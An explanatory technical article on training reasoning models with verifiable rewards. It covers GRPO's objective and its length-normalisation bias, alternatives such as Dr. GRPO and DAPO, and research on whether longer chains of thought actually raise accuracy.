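# Training reasoning models for correct answers rather than longer chains of thought

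## How reasoning models are trained from checked answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. To build one, developers take a language model that already predicts text well and have it attempt many problems with known answers. A program checks each attempt, and the training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

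During this training, a model's solutions often get longer while its score rises. The model may have learned to reason better, or only to write more. The basic reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so any pressure towards longer text must come from the problems, the checking, or the formula that turns rewards into changes in the model.

### One problem, one training step

One example problem, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is to find the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The answer is 492. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It generates a response, which includes both the working and the final answer, by sampling one token at a time, so repeated attempts at the same problem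 can produce different responses.

Suppose four sampled responses end in 492, 492, 496 and 498. The third answer is wrong because it is not a multiple of 3, and the fourth because it is not a multiple of 4. A verifier, here a short program, compares each final answer with the stored one and returns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. It does not check the working, so a response that reaches 492 in two lines receives the same reward as one that reaches it after three pages of detours.

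The next step turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline. R1's training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its baseline is the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem together with the response itself:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

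Here r_i is the reward of response i, m is the mean reward of the group, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This uses the population form of the standard deviation, as do Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey.)

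If only one of the four had been right, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct response would then have received an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Wang and colleagues note that some later methods discard these groups. In effect, the policy learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

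Last, GRPO updates the token probabilities, giving every token in a response the same advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in the two responses that ended in 492, in the context where it appeared, and lowers the probability of each token in the other two. This is crude, because if the response that ended in 498 began with a sound remark about multiples of 12, the update makes that remark less likely along with the mistake that followed. It also makes a pointless detour in a correct response more likely. The method relies on many responses to compensate, since steps that appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones should become more likely on balance.

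Real runs are much larger than the example. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, Guo and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 32 problems per step. Besides the reward for accuracy, they added an equally weighted reward for putting the chain of thought between designated tags.

### The full GRPO objective

The quantity that GRPO maximises is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\frac1{L_i}\sum_t\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{it}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{it},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}\Big]$$

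where θ stands for the model's parameters, G for the number of responses in the group and L_i for the length of response i in tokens. The first sum runs over the responses and the second over the tokens of each response. The ratio ρ is the probability that the current policy gives to a token, divided by the probability that the token had when the response was drawn. It matters because developers often make several updates from one round of sampling. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time for R1-Zero and split them into 16 batches, so from the second batch on, the policy was no longer quite the one that had produced the text. The clip function removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a fraction ε in the direction that the advantage favours.

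The last term, a KL divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues drop the term. They reason that a learned reward model is accurate only near the text on which it was trained, whereas a rule that compares answers does not have this limit.

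Two divisions in the formula affect how much each token counts. Dividing by L_i averages over the tokens of a response, so a token in a 1,000-token response carries a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response with the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each problem separately and gives extra weight to problems that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by length pushes the policy toward longer wrong answers.

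Practice has since diverged. According to Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 leaves out the standard deviation and divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, while Mistral AI's Magistral divides by the total length of the group and computes the standard deviation across the batch. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, keeps both of the original divisions. For R1, Guo and colleagues print a shorter form of the objective, with one ratio per response and no division by length, so it is unclear from their formula whether the code that trained R1-Zero divided by length.

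### Other ways to learn from the same checks

GRPO took its clipped ratio from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which computes advantages differently. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict from each unfinished response how much reward is still to come, so the advantage can differ from token to token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as the expected reward after a particular choice minus the expected reward from the same point averaged over the policy's choices. The usual estimate combines the value model's predictions with the final reward, in proportions set by a parameter λ. At λ = 1, later predictions have no effect, and the estimate is the final reward minus the prediction at that token.

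The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of compute. Long chains of thought also make its task harder, because a model may later retract what it has written. Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at the common setting of 0.95, but nearly as well with λ at 1. These results suggest that GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute and less tuning. Guo and colleagues also note that PPO, unlike GRPO, normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token. These penalties add up over a long response, which may limit length.

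A simpler method is supervised training on accepted solutions. Developers sample responses, keep the ones that pass the check, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. Wrong responses don't influence the training. DeepSeek used this method in a middle stage of building R1, collecting about 600,000 reasoning samples from an earlier checkpoint and filtering out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The mathematical samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and a model trained to imitate them will learn their length as well as their method.

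Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same problem x. Its loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability over the rejected one, relative to the reference copy. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order produce the largest updates. Researchers devised DPO for human preferences, but a verifier can supply the pairs just as well. For example, the preferred response might end in 492 and the rejected one in 498.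 Standard DPO draws no new responses during training.

### What does the checking

All of these methods need a way to tell which responses are correct. For mathematics, this is usually a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The model puts its answer in an agreed place, such as a box, so the program can find it. DeepSeek used the algebra software SymPy to parse and compare expressions when it selected solutions for R1's first supervised stage. For multiple-choice questions, the program only has to check whether the model chose the correct option. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training problems because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

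For programming, the verifier runs the submitted code on test cases. Good tests can take work to obtain. DeepSeek gathered several thousand problems from the competition sites Codeforces and AtCoder. The original tests are not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. Engineers then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected the remaining tests that known incorrect submissions failed.

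A language model can judge answers that no simple rule can check, though every kind of verifier makes some errors. For part of R1's supervised data, DeepSeek-V3 was given the question, the reference answer and the answer under evaluation, and told to write an analysis before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

### The lengthening of R1-Zero's responses

DeepSeek's R1-Zero training run made longer responses look like a sign of progress. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, and the average length of its responses to the training problems grew steadily over the same 10,400 steps. Part of the growth in length came from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had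 presumably been cutting off some responses before they reached an answer, and if so, the extra room did help accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when the length limit changed. In one response from partway through training, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. The researchers present such passages as strategies that emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone teaching them.

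Many readers took the same view. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) relayed DeepSeek's account that its model had learnt reasoning-like strategies of its own, such as verifying its workings. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that people "frequently interpreted" the growing length as evidence of advanced reasoning.

That reading needs a comparison with the model before training. Liu and colleagues made one by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 MATH problems with R1-Zero's prompt. It already produced "Aha", "wait" and proposals to verify the problem. In answering a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the base models they examined, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, showed some self-reflection. The researchers detected it by combining a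 search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" with a check by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. They counted a problem if even one of eight responses showed self-reflection, so the result shows that the behaviour was present in base models without showing that it was common.

DeepSeek's own paper makes the finding less surprising. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI models, and that the base model had been trained on a good deal of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning could therefore select from reflective passages that the base model already produced, and it made them more frequent in R1-Zero.

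More reflection did not reliably mean more correct answers. Liu and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with reflection to those without. In nearly half the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is limited evidence against reflection, because a model may reflect most when a solution is already going badly. The researchers also say that reflection might still help exploration during training.

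R1-Zero is clearly more accurate than its base model, and corrected most of the responses that the base model got wrong on the same 500 problems. Its correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and its incorrect ones averaged 8,206, compared with 1,039. Both grew about eightfold, so the increase in length was not specific to responses in which the reasoning had worked. If DeepSeek's word counts are totals per response, longer text alone would roughly account for the five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words, though the two measurements come from different sets of problems.

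## Whether longer reasoning is more accurate

R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, but training changed the model in many ways at once, so we can't tell from the two trends alone whether the extra text helped. Researchers have since compared length and accuracy in three ways. Some check whether a model's correct responses are shorter than its incorrect ones. Some make a trained model write more before it answers. Others train versions of the same model to write at different lengths and compare their accuracy. These methods can give different results for the same model.

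### Correct and incorrect responses

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the average length of correct and incorrect responses from four models. One was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's responses. On MATH500, 500 problems drawn from MATH, its 3,314 correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its 686 incorrect ones averaged 11,519. On AIME 2024 the averages were 7,462 and 14,269. The gap was smaller for Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model. Its correct responses on MATH500 averaged 529 tokens and its incorrect ones 1,107, while on multiple-choice questions in science and engineering the averages were 383 and 406. In chemistry, *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that incorrect responses were longer across the ten best models on its benchmark.

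Incorrect responses being longer on average doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard problems lead to both long responses and wrong ones. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem and a hard problem ten times each. It writes 1,000 tokens every time on the easy one and is right nine times, and writes 10,000 tokens every time on the hard one and is right once. Its correct responses then average 1,900 tokens and its incorrect ones 9,100, even though correct and incorrect responses to the same problem were equally long.

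Models tend to write more on harder problems, at least on those they can solve. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the MATH problems that both models solved every time, and 2,833 on those that only DeepScaleR solved every time, which are presumably harder. The pattern did not hold consistently on problems beyond the models' ability. The models sometimes wrote less on problems that both always failed than on problems that only one always failed.

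A limit on length widens the gap further, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong and is also as long as a response can be. Su and colleagues set the limit at about 8,000 tokens. Incorrect responses to MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens for both models, compared with fewer than 3,000 for correct ones, so many of the incorrect responses had probably reached the limit. Some of these would never have finished, and were long because the model had already failed. Fatemi and colleagues describe "deadends", states from which a correct answer has become unlikely, which they say often take the form of endless repetition.

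The link between length and error also varies among larger models. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, sorted each model's responses to MATH problems into ten equal groups by length. The full-size R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its third and fourth shortest groups but only 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which routinely writes long responses, was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest group. Each group mixed easy and hard problems, so these figures partly reflect difficulty.

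### Longer and shorter responses to the same problem

Comparing several responses to the same problem removes differences in difficulty between problems. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, drew 20 responses to each question from four models with 32 to 670 billion parameters. They excluded responses that had not finished thinking within 32,768 tokens. On three mathematics competitions, the largest model's shortest response to each question was correct 83.3% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a random response and 58.9% for the longest. That model was a later version of R1. For a 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model, the figures were 63.4%, 47.7% and 28.9%.

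The pattern was weaker outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, R1's shortest responses scored 75.8% and randomly chosen ones scored 76.2%. On the hardest third of the questions for each model, correct responses were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer.

Very short responses can also be less accurate. Su and colleagues ranked ten responses to each question by length, for two models on two sets of problems. The second-shortest response was the most accurate in two of the four combinations of model and problem set, the shortest in one and the fourth-shortest in the other.

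He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found a similar peak in Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, but mainly on questions that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct responses. Length mattered little on questions that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed, partly because a success rate near 0% or 100% has little room to vary with length.

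Even among attempts at the same problem, a response may be long because it went wrong early. *Re²* (2026) reports that longer responses were less accurate across 128 attempts at each problem. To test whether early errors explain this, the paper cuts responses off partway and has the model complete them again. As more text was kept, accuracy more often fell far below what the model achieved when starting afresh. The model had trouble recovering from a poor start, and its attempts to recover made the response longer.

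Hassid and colleagues found signs of the same struggle when they counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In mathematics, incorrect responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B contained an average of 352 such words, compared with 95 in correct responses. Correct responses usually contained fewer even among responses of similar length, though R1 was an exception in mathematics. Choosing the shortest of several responses can therefore raise accuracy even if shortening any particular response would not.

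### Making a fixed model think longer

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) directly varied the length of a model's reasoning. A reasoning model ends its chain of thought with a special marker. Whenever the model was about to produce that marker, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait", so the model had to continue. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The researchers found a similar rise and fall on MATH500 and AIME 2024, and in two other distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

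To investigate the cause, they sampled several final answers after each added "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they differ more. On MATH500, entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy gained about 1.5 points. Entropy then climbed to 3.0, and accuracy fell to 78.3%, below the 83.2% the model had reached without intervention.

Ghosal and colleagues account for this with a simple mathematical model. They treat answers as points on a line, spread in a normal distribution. The reward is a bell curve centred on the correct answer. If d is the distance between the two centres and v is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

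$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}$$

If the answers centre on a wrong answer, spreading them out at first brings more of them near the correct one, which raises the exponential in the numerator. It also thins the answers out everywhere, which raises the denominator. The expected reward peaks when v equals d². If the answers already centre on the correct one, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

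The researchers go further than their evidence when they conclude that the early gains are an illusion produced by more varied answers rather than better reasoning. Entropy rose alongside accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the gain. Whatever the cause, a rise in accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% is useful to anyone who asks a question only once. The mathematical model also gives partial reward for near misses, whereas a verifier gives no reward for 491 when the answer is 492.

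Zhai and colleagues cut short the reasoning in 1,880 correct responses from four models. They stopped it after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and made the model answer each time. Depending on the model and problem set, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could first answer correctly. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, one step was enough for at least half of the responses. R1 needed more steps on harder problems, averaging 19 at the highest MATH level and 1.6 at the lowest.

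These figures overstate how much text a user could save. Finding the earliest sufficient step requires knowing the right answer, and a model that answers correctly after one step may give a different answer after the next. The measurement also leaves out every response that ended with a wrong answer.

Inserting "Wait" forces a model to reason past the point where it would normally stop, and other ways of adding reasoning have worked better. Many current models have an effort setting that lets users choose how much the model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On AIME 2026, the average response grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

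Some reasoning is often much better than none, even on questions of fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with thinking switched on and off. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% at minimal effort to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%.

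The most capable models can benefit from far larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested frontier models with between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. However, the models used these tokens across many calls rather than in one long chain of thought. The researchers capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call, the budget at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, another of the benchmarks, reportedly peaks. In the main experiments, the models could submit up to 999 answers, summarize earlier work to free space and, on some benchmarks, use tools. In one condition, they also learned whether each submission was correct.

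### Training models to write more or less

A model that learns to write more during training may also learn to use the extra text. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tested this by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base several times each on the same mathematics problems, varying how the training treated length. Every run used 64 problems per step, 16 responses per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. All runs of a given model on a given task lasted the same number of steps.

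The researchers compared five methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two had no length penalty. These were the original GRPO objective and a variant called DAPO, which averages over all the tokens in the group instead of within each response. The other three favoured shorter correct responses, each at several strengths. The researchers left out a sixth method, which trains only on the shorter responses in each group, because they could not get it to shorten the output. For the two Qwen3 models, they used only DAPO and the penalty that is stronger on problems the model usually solves. They also used those two methods to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems.

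The researchers tested the resulting models on four sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems, generating 16 or 64 responses per problem. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was most accurate at an intermediate response length on all four mathematics sets and showed the same pattern in programming. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000.

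In other results, longer responses did less harm, and in some, accuracy rose with length. Among the versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained with a penalty, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on three of the four mathematics sets. The version trained without a penalty wrote longer responses and matched or slightly exceeded that peak. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length across the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues note that AIME 2025 was the hardest of the four sets, and suggest that even the models with the longest responses had not reached the length at which accuracy would start to fall.

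AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 24.7% and 19.5% is about one and a half problems. The same model showed opposite trends on two years of the competition, which is a reason not to treat 6,600 tokens as a general optimum.

The researchers used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to rule out two simpler explanations for the peak. The pattern remained when they doubled the test-time limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so truncation was not the main cause. It also remained when they compared models after equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps. However, they could not completely isolate the effect of length, because each penalty also changes which responses the training reinforces.

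Other experiments suggest that training can make responses much shorter with only a small loss of accuracy. Fatemi and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B further reinforcement learning on just eight problems. Its responses to MATH500 shrank from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose slightly, but only because it gained 12.5 points on multiple-choice science questions, while it lost a little on all three mathematics benchmarks. Su and colleagues trained their two models to prefer the shorter of two responses without checking whether either was correct. Responses became 30% to 60% shorter, mostly because incorrect ones shrank, and there was no large loss of accuracy.

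Rewarding length directly can produce text that doesn't contribute to the reasoning. When He and colleagues added a bonus for longer responses, the models wrote more, but later in training repetition increased as the responses got longer.

### The most common answer and the single response

Nohara and colleagues explain their peak by separating two measures. Sample accuracy is the average share of responses that are correct, and it is the figure that most papers report. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. They also define mode leakage, the average share of responses that give some other answer than the most common one:

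$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}(1-p_q)$$

Here Q is the set of problems, and p_q is the share of responses to problem q that give the most common answer. Leakage measures disagreement among responses, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a leakage of zero. For programming problems, two programs count as the same answer if they produce the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

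Mode accuracy can rise while sample accuracy falls. Suppose two versions of a model, one trained to write less and one to write more, each attempt three problems ten times:

| Problem | Version that writes less | Version that writes more |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 correct | 7 correct, 3 wrong |
| B | 10 correct | 7 correct, 3 wrong |
| C | 2 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer | 4 correct, 6 split evenly among three wrong answers |
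| Sample accuracy | 22 of 30 (73%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Mode accuracy | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mode leakage | 7% | 40% |

The version that writes more gives the right answer to problem C more often than any other single answer. It has also become less reliable on problems A and B, which the other version always solves.

The trained models followed this pattern in most settings. As responses grew longer, mode accuracy kept rising after sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. On MATH500, mode leakage rose steadily with length for Qwen3-4B-Base. For the other two models, it was lowest near the length with the best sample accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. Answers from short responses varied because the model had not settled on one. Answers from long responses also varied, but the most common answer was more often right. In these experiments, training for longer responses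 therefore moved the centre of the answers towards the correct one as well as spreading them out, whereas in Ghosal and colleagues' account extra thinking only spreads the answers out around the same centre.

For someone who asks a model once, sample accuracy is what matters, and a version that writes at an intermediate length will often be the better choice. Someone who can sample many responses and take a majority vote may do better with a version that writes more, but only if the vote is large enough. In three new attempts at problem C, the longer-writing version in the example would get at least two correct only about 35% of the time.

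Voting also uses tokens, so a version that writes twice as much gets half as many votes from the same token budget. Ghosal and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem. Compared with a single ordinary response, accuracy rose by about 10 points when the tokens were used for separate attempts and a vote, and fell by about 12 when they were used for one chain extended with "Wait".

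Hassid and colleagues reduce the compute needed for voting by starting several responses in parallel, stopping as soon as three have finished thinking, and taking the majority answer among those three. With R1 and a budget of about 100,000 thinking tokens per question, this was roughly 4% more accurate than a vote among responses that had all run to the end.

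## How the training loss makes wrong answers longer

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes wrong answers longer. Fatemi and colleagues dispute their reasoning but agree about the effect. They also describe another source of lengthening in PPO.

### Dividing by the length of each response

Suppose a model samples four responses to one problem. Two are correct, with 500 and 1,000 tokens, and two are wrong, with 500 and 5,000 tokens. The correct responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. GRPO spreads each advantage evenly over the tokens of its response, so every token of the short wrong response gets a weight of −1/500 and every token of the long one gets −1/5,000. (Averaging over the group multiplies all the weights by a further 1/4, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

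The weights in each wrong response add up to −1, so GRPO may seem to treat the two equally. The policy gradient, the standard formula for increasing an expected score, shows why it doesn't. Let π(o) be the probability that the model writes the complete response o, and let f(o) be any score for that response. Then

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[f(o)]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[f(o)\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(o_t\mid o_{<t})\Big]$$

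where ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Shen and colleagues derive the formula from the fact that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The sum appears because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. To raise the expected reward, f should be the reward, and every token in a response should carry the full reward of that response.

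GRPO multiplies the sum by A/L instead, where A is the advantage and L is the length. If we treat the group's mean and standard deviation as fixed, the same formula shows that GRPO's update raises the expected value of A/L. Dividing by length therefore works like a hidden change to the reward. In the example, the four responses have A/L values of +0.002, +0.001, −0.002 and −0.0002. A model can raise its average A/L by making its correct responses shorter and its wrong ones longer, without solving any more problems.

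The model can't predict with certainty which answers will be wrong, but it can respond to signs of a likely error, such as a hard problem or a stalled calculation. The hidden reward should therefore widen the length gap between correct and wrong responses. Its effect on average length is harder to predict because the advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the pressure to shorten correct responses partly offsets the pressure to lengthen wrong ones.

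### Dividing by a group total or by a constant

DAPO, one of the methods in Nohara and colleagues' experiments, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. In the example the total is 7,000, so every token has a weight of 1/7,000. Liu and colleagues propose dividing by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens that a response may contain. They call their method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". With a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the three methods give these weights per token:

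| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1/500 | +1/7,000 | +1/8,000 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1/1,000 | +1/7,000 | +1/8,000 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1/500 | −1/7,000 | −1/8,000 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1/5,000 | −1/7,000 | −1/8,000 |

Dr. GRPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would make its advantages +0.5 and −0.5 here. The table uses +1 and −1 to show the effect of length alone. The standard deviation depends on how many responses are correct, not on their length, so removing it changes how much each problem counts without favouring short or long responses to the same problem.

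DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens in the group equally, but DAPO's divisor still includes the response's own length, so a wrong response gets a smaller penalty per token when it is longer. If the 5,000-token wrong response had stopped at 500 tokens, the group total would have been 2,500, and each token in that response would have had a weight of −1/2,500 instead of −1/7,000. The extra length reduces the penalty per token 2.8-fold under DAPO, compared with tenfold under GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, the weight is −1/8,000 at either length.

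The remaining bias shrinks when the token total used as the divisor covers more responses, because each response then has less effect on it. OLMo 3 divides by the total for the whole batch. In a batch of 512 responses averaging 5,000 tokens, lengthening one response from 500 to 5,000 tokens changes that total by less than 0.2%.

Only a true constant keeps the gradient unbiased, which means that the average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. A constant divisor changes the size of the update but not its direction. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from the reward doesn't change the direction either, because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1:

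$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\big]=b\sum_o\nabla\pi(o)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

After division by length, the baseline term becomes b/L, which differs from response to response, so it no longer cancels.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it isn't quite a fixed baseline. For a correct response in the example, the other three have a mean reward of 1/3, so comparing it with them alone would give an advantage of 2/3. Subtracting the mean of all four gives 1/2. The two versions always differ by a factor of G/(G−1), where G is the group size, so using the full group's mean only rescales the update. Liu and colleagues use this to complete their proof that Dr. GRPO is unbiased. Strictly, the proof covers only the first update after sampling, because the result no longer holds exactly once the policy has changed and clipping removes some tokens from the update.

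Weighting every token equally makes the update unbiased on average over many groups, but the update from a single group can be noisy. In the example, the 5,000-token response accounts for 71% of the total weight, so one long failure can dominate the update for its problem. Fatemi and colleagues raise a different concern, that removing the length from the denominator makes the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Dividing the loss by a constant of about that size avoids this.

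Published advice on whether to average "by token" or "by sequence" is confusing, partly because averaging by sequence can mean two things. GRPO averages the tokens within each sequence and then averages across sequences, which produces the unequal weights in the table. Dr. GRPO adds up the tokens in each sequence and then averages the sums, which produces equal weights. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) calls the remedies in both DAPO and Dr. GRPO a "sample-level loss", while *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls DAPO's token-level. The handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits Dr. GRPO with removing the bias. In the worked group, Dr. GRPO does remove it, while DAPO's token-level average only reduces it. Developers can tell whether a training library has the bias by checking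 what the code divides by, rather than relying on the option's name.

### Training with and without the division

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from MATH. They used DeepSeek's prompt for R1-Zero and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to rise more slowly, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong responses than the one trained with GRPO.

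A similar difference appeared with Llama-3.2-3B after further pretraining on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which could have been mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

The division by length therefore explains only part of the lengthening. Dr. GRPO's loss does not favor longer or shorter responses, yet responses still grew while the reward was rising quickly. The simplest explanation is that longer responses were more often correct at that stage, so rewarding correct answers also made responses longer. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives less weight to problems the model nearly always fails. These problems often have long responses, so some of the difference in length between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may come from that change.

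Liu and colleagues also examined the code of five open-source implementations of PPO: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published formula adds up the loss terms for a response's tokens without dividing by the response's length. In March 2025, all five implementations divided by length anyway, a mismatch that predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where code packs text into fixed-size windows, so averaging over a window divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the divisor varies with the length of each response.

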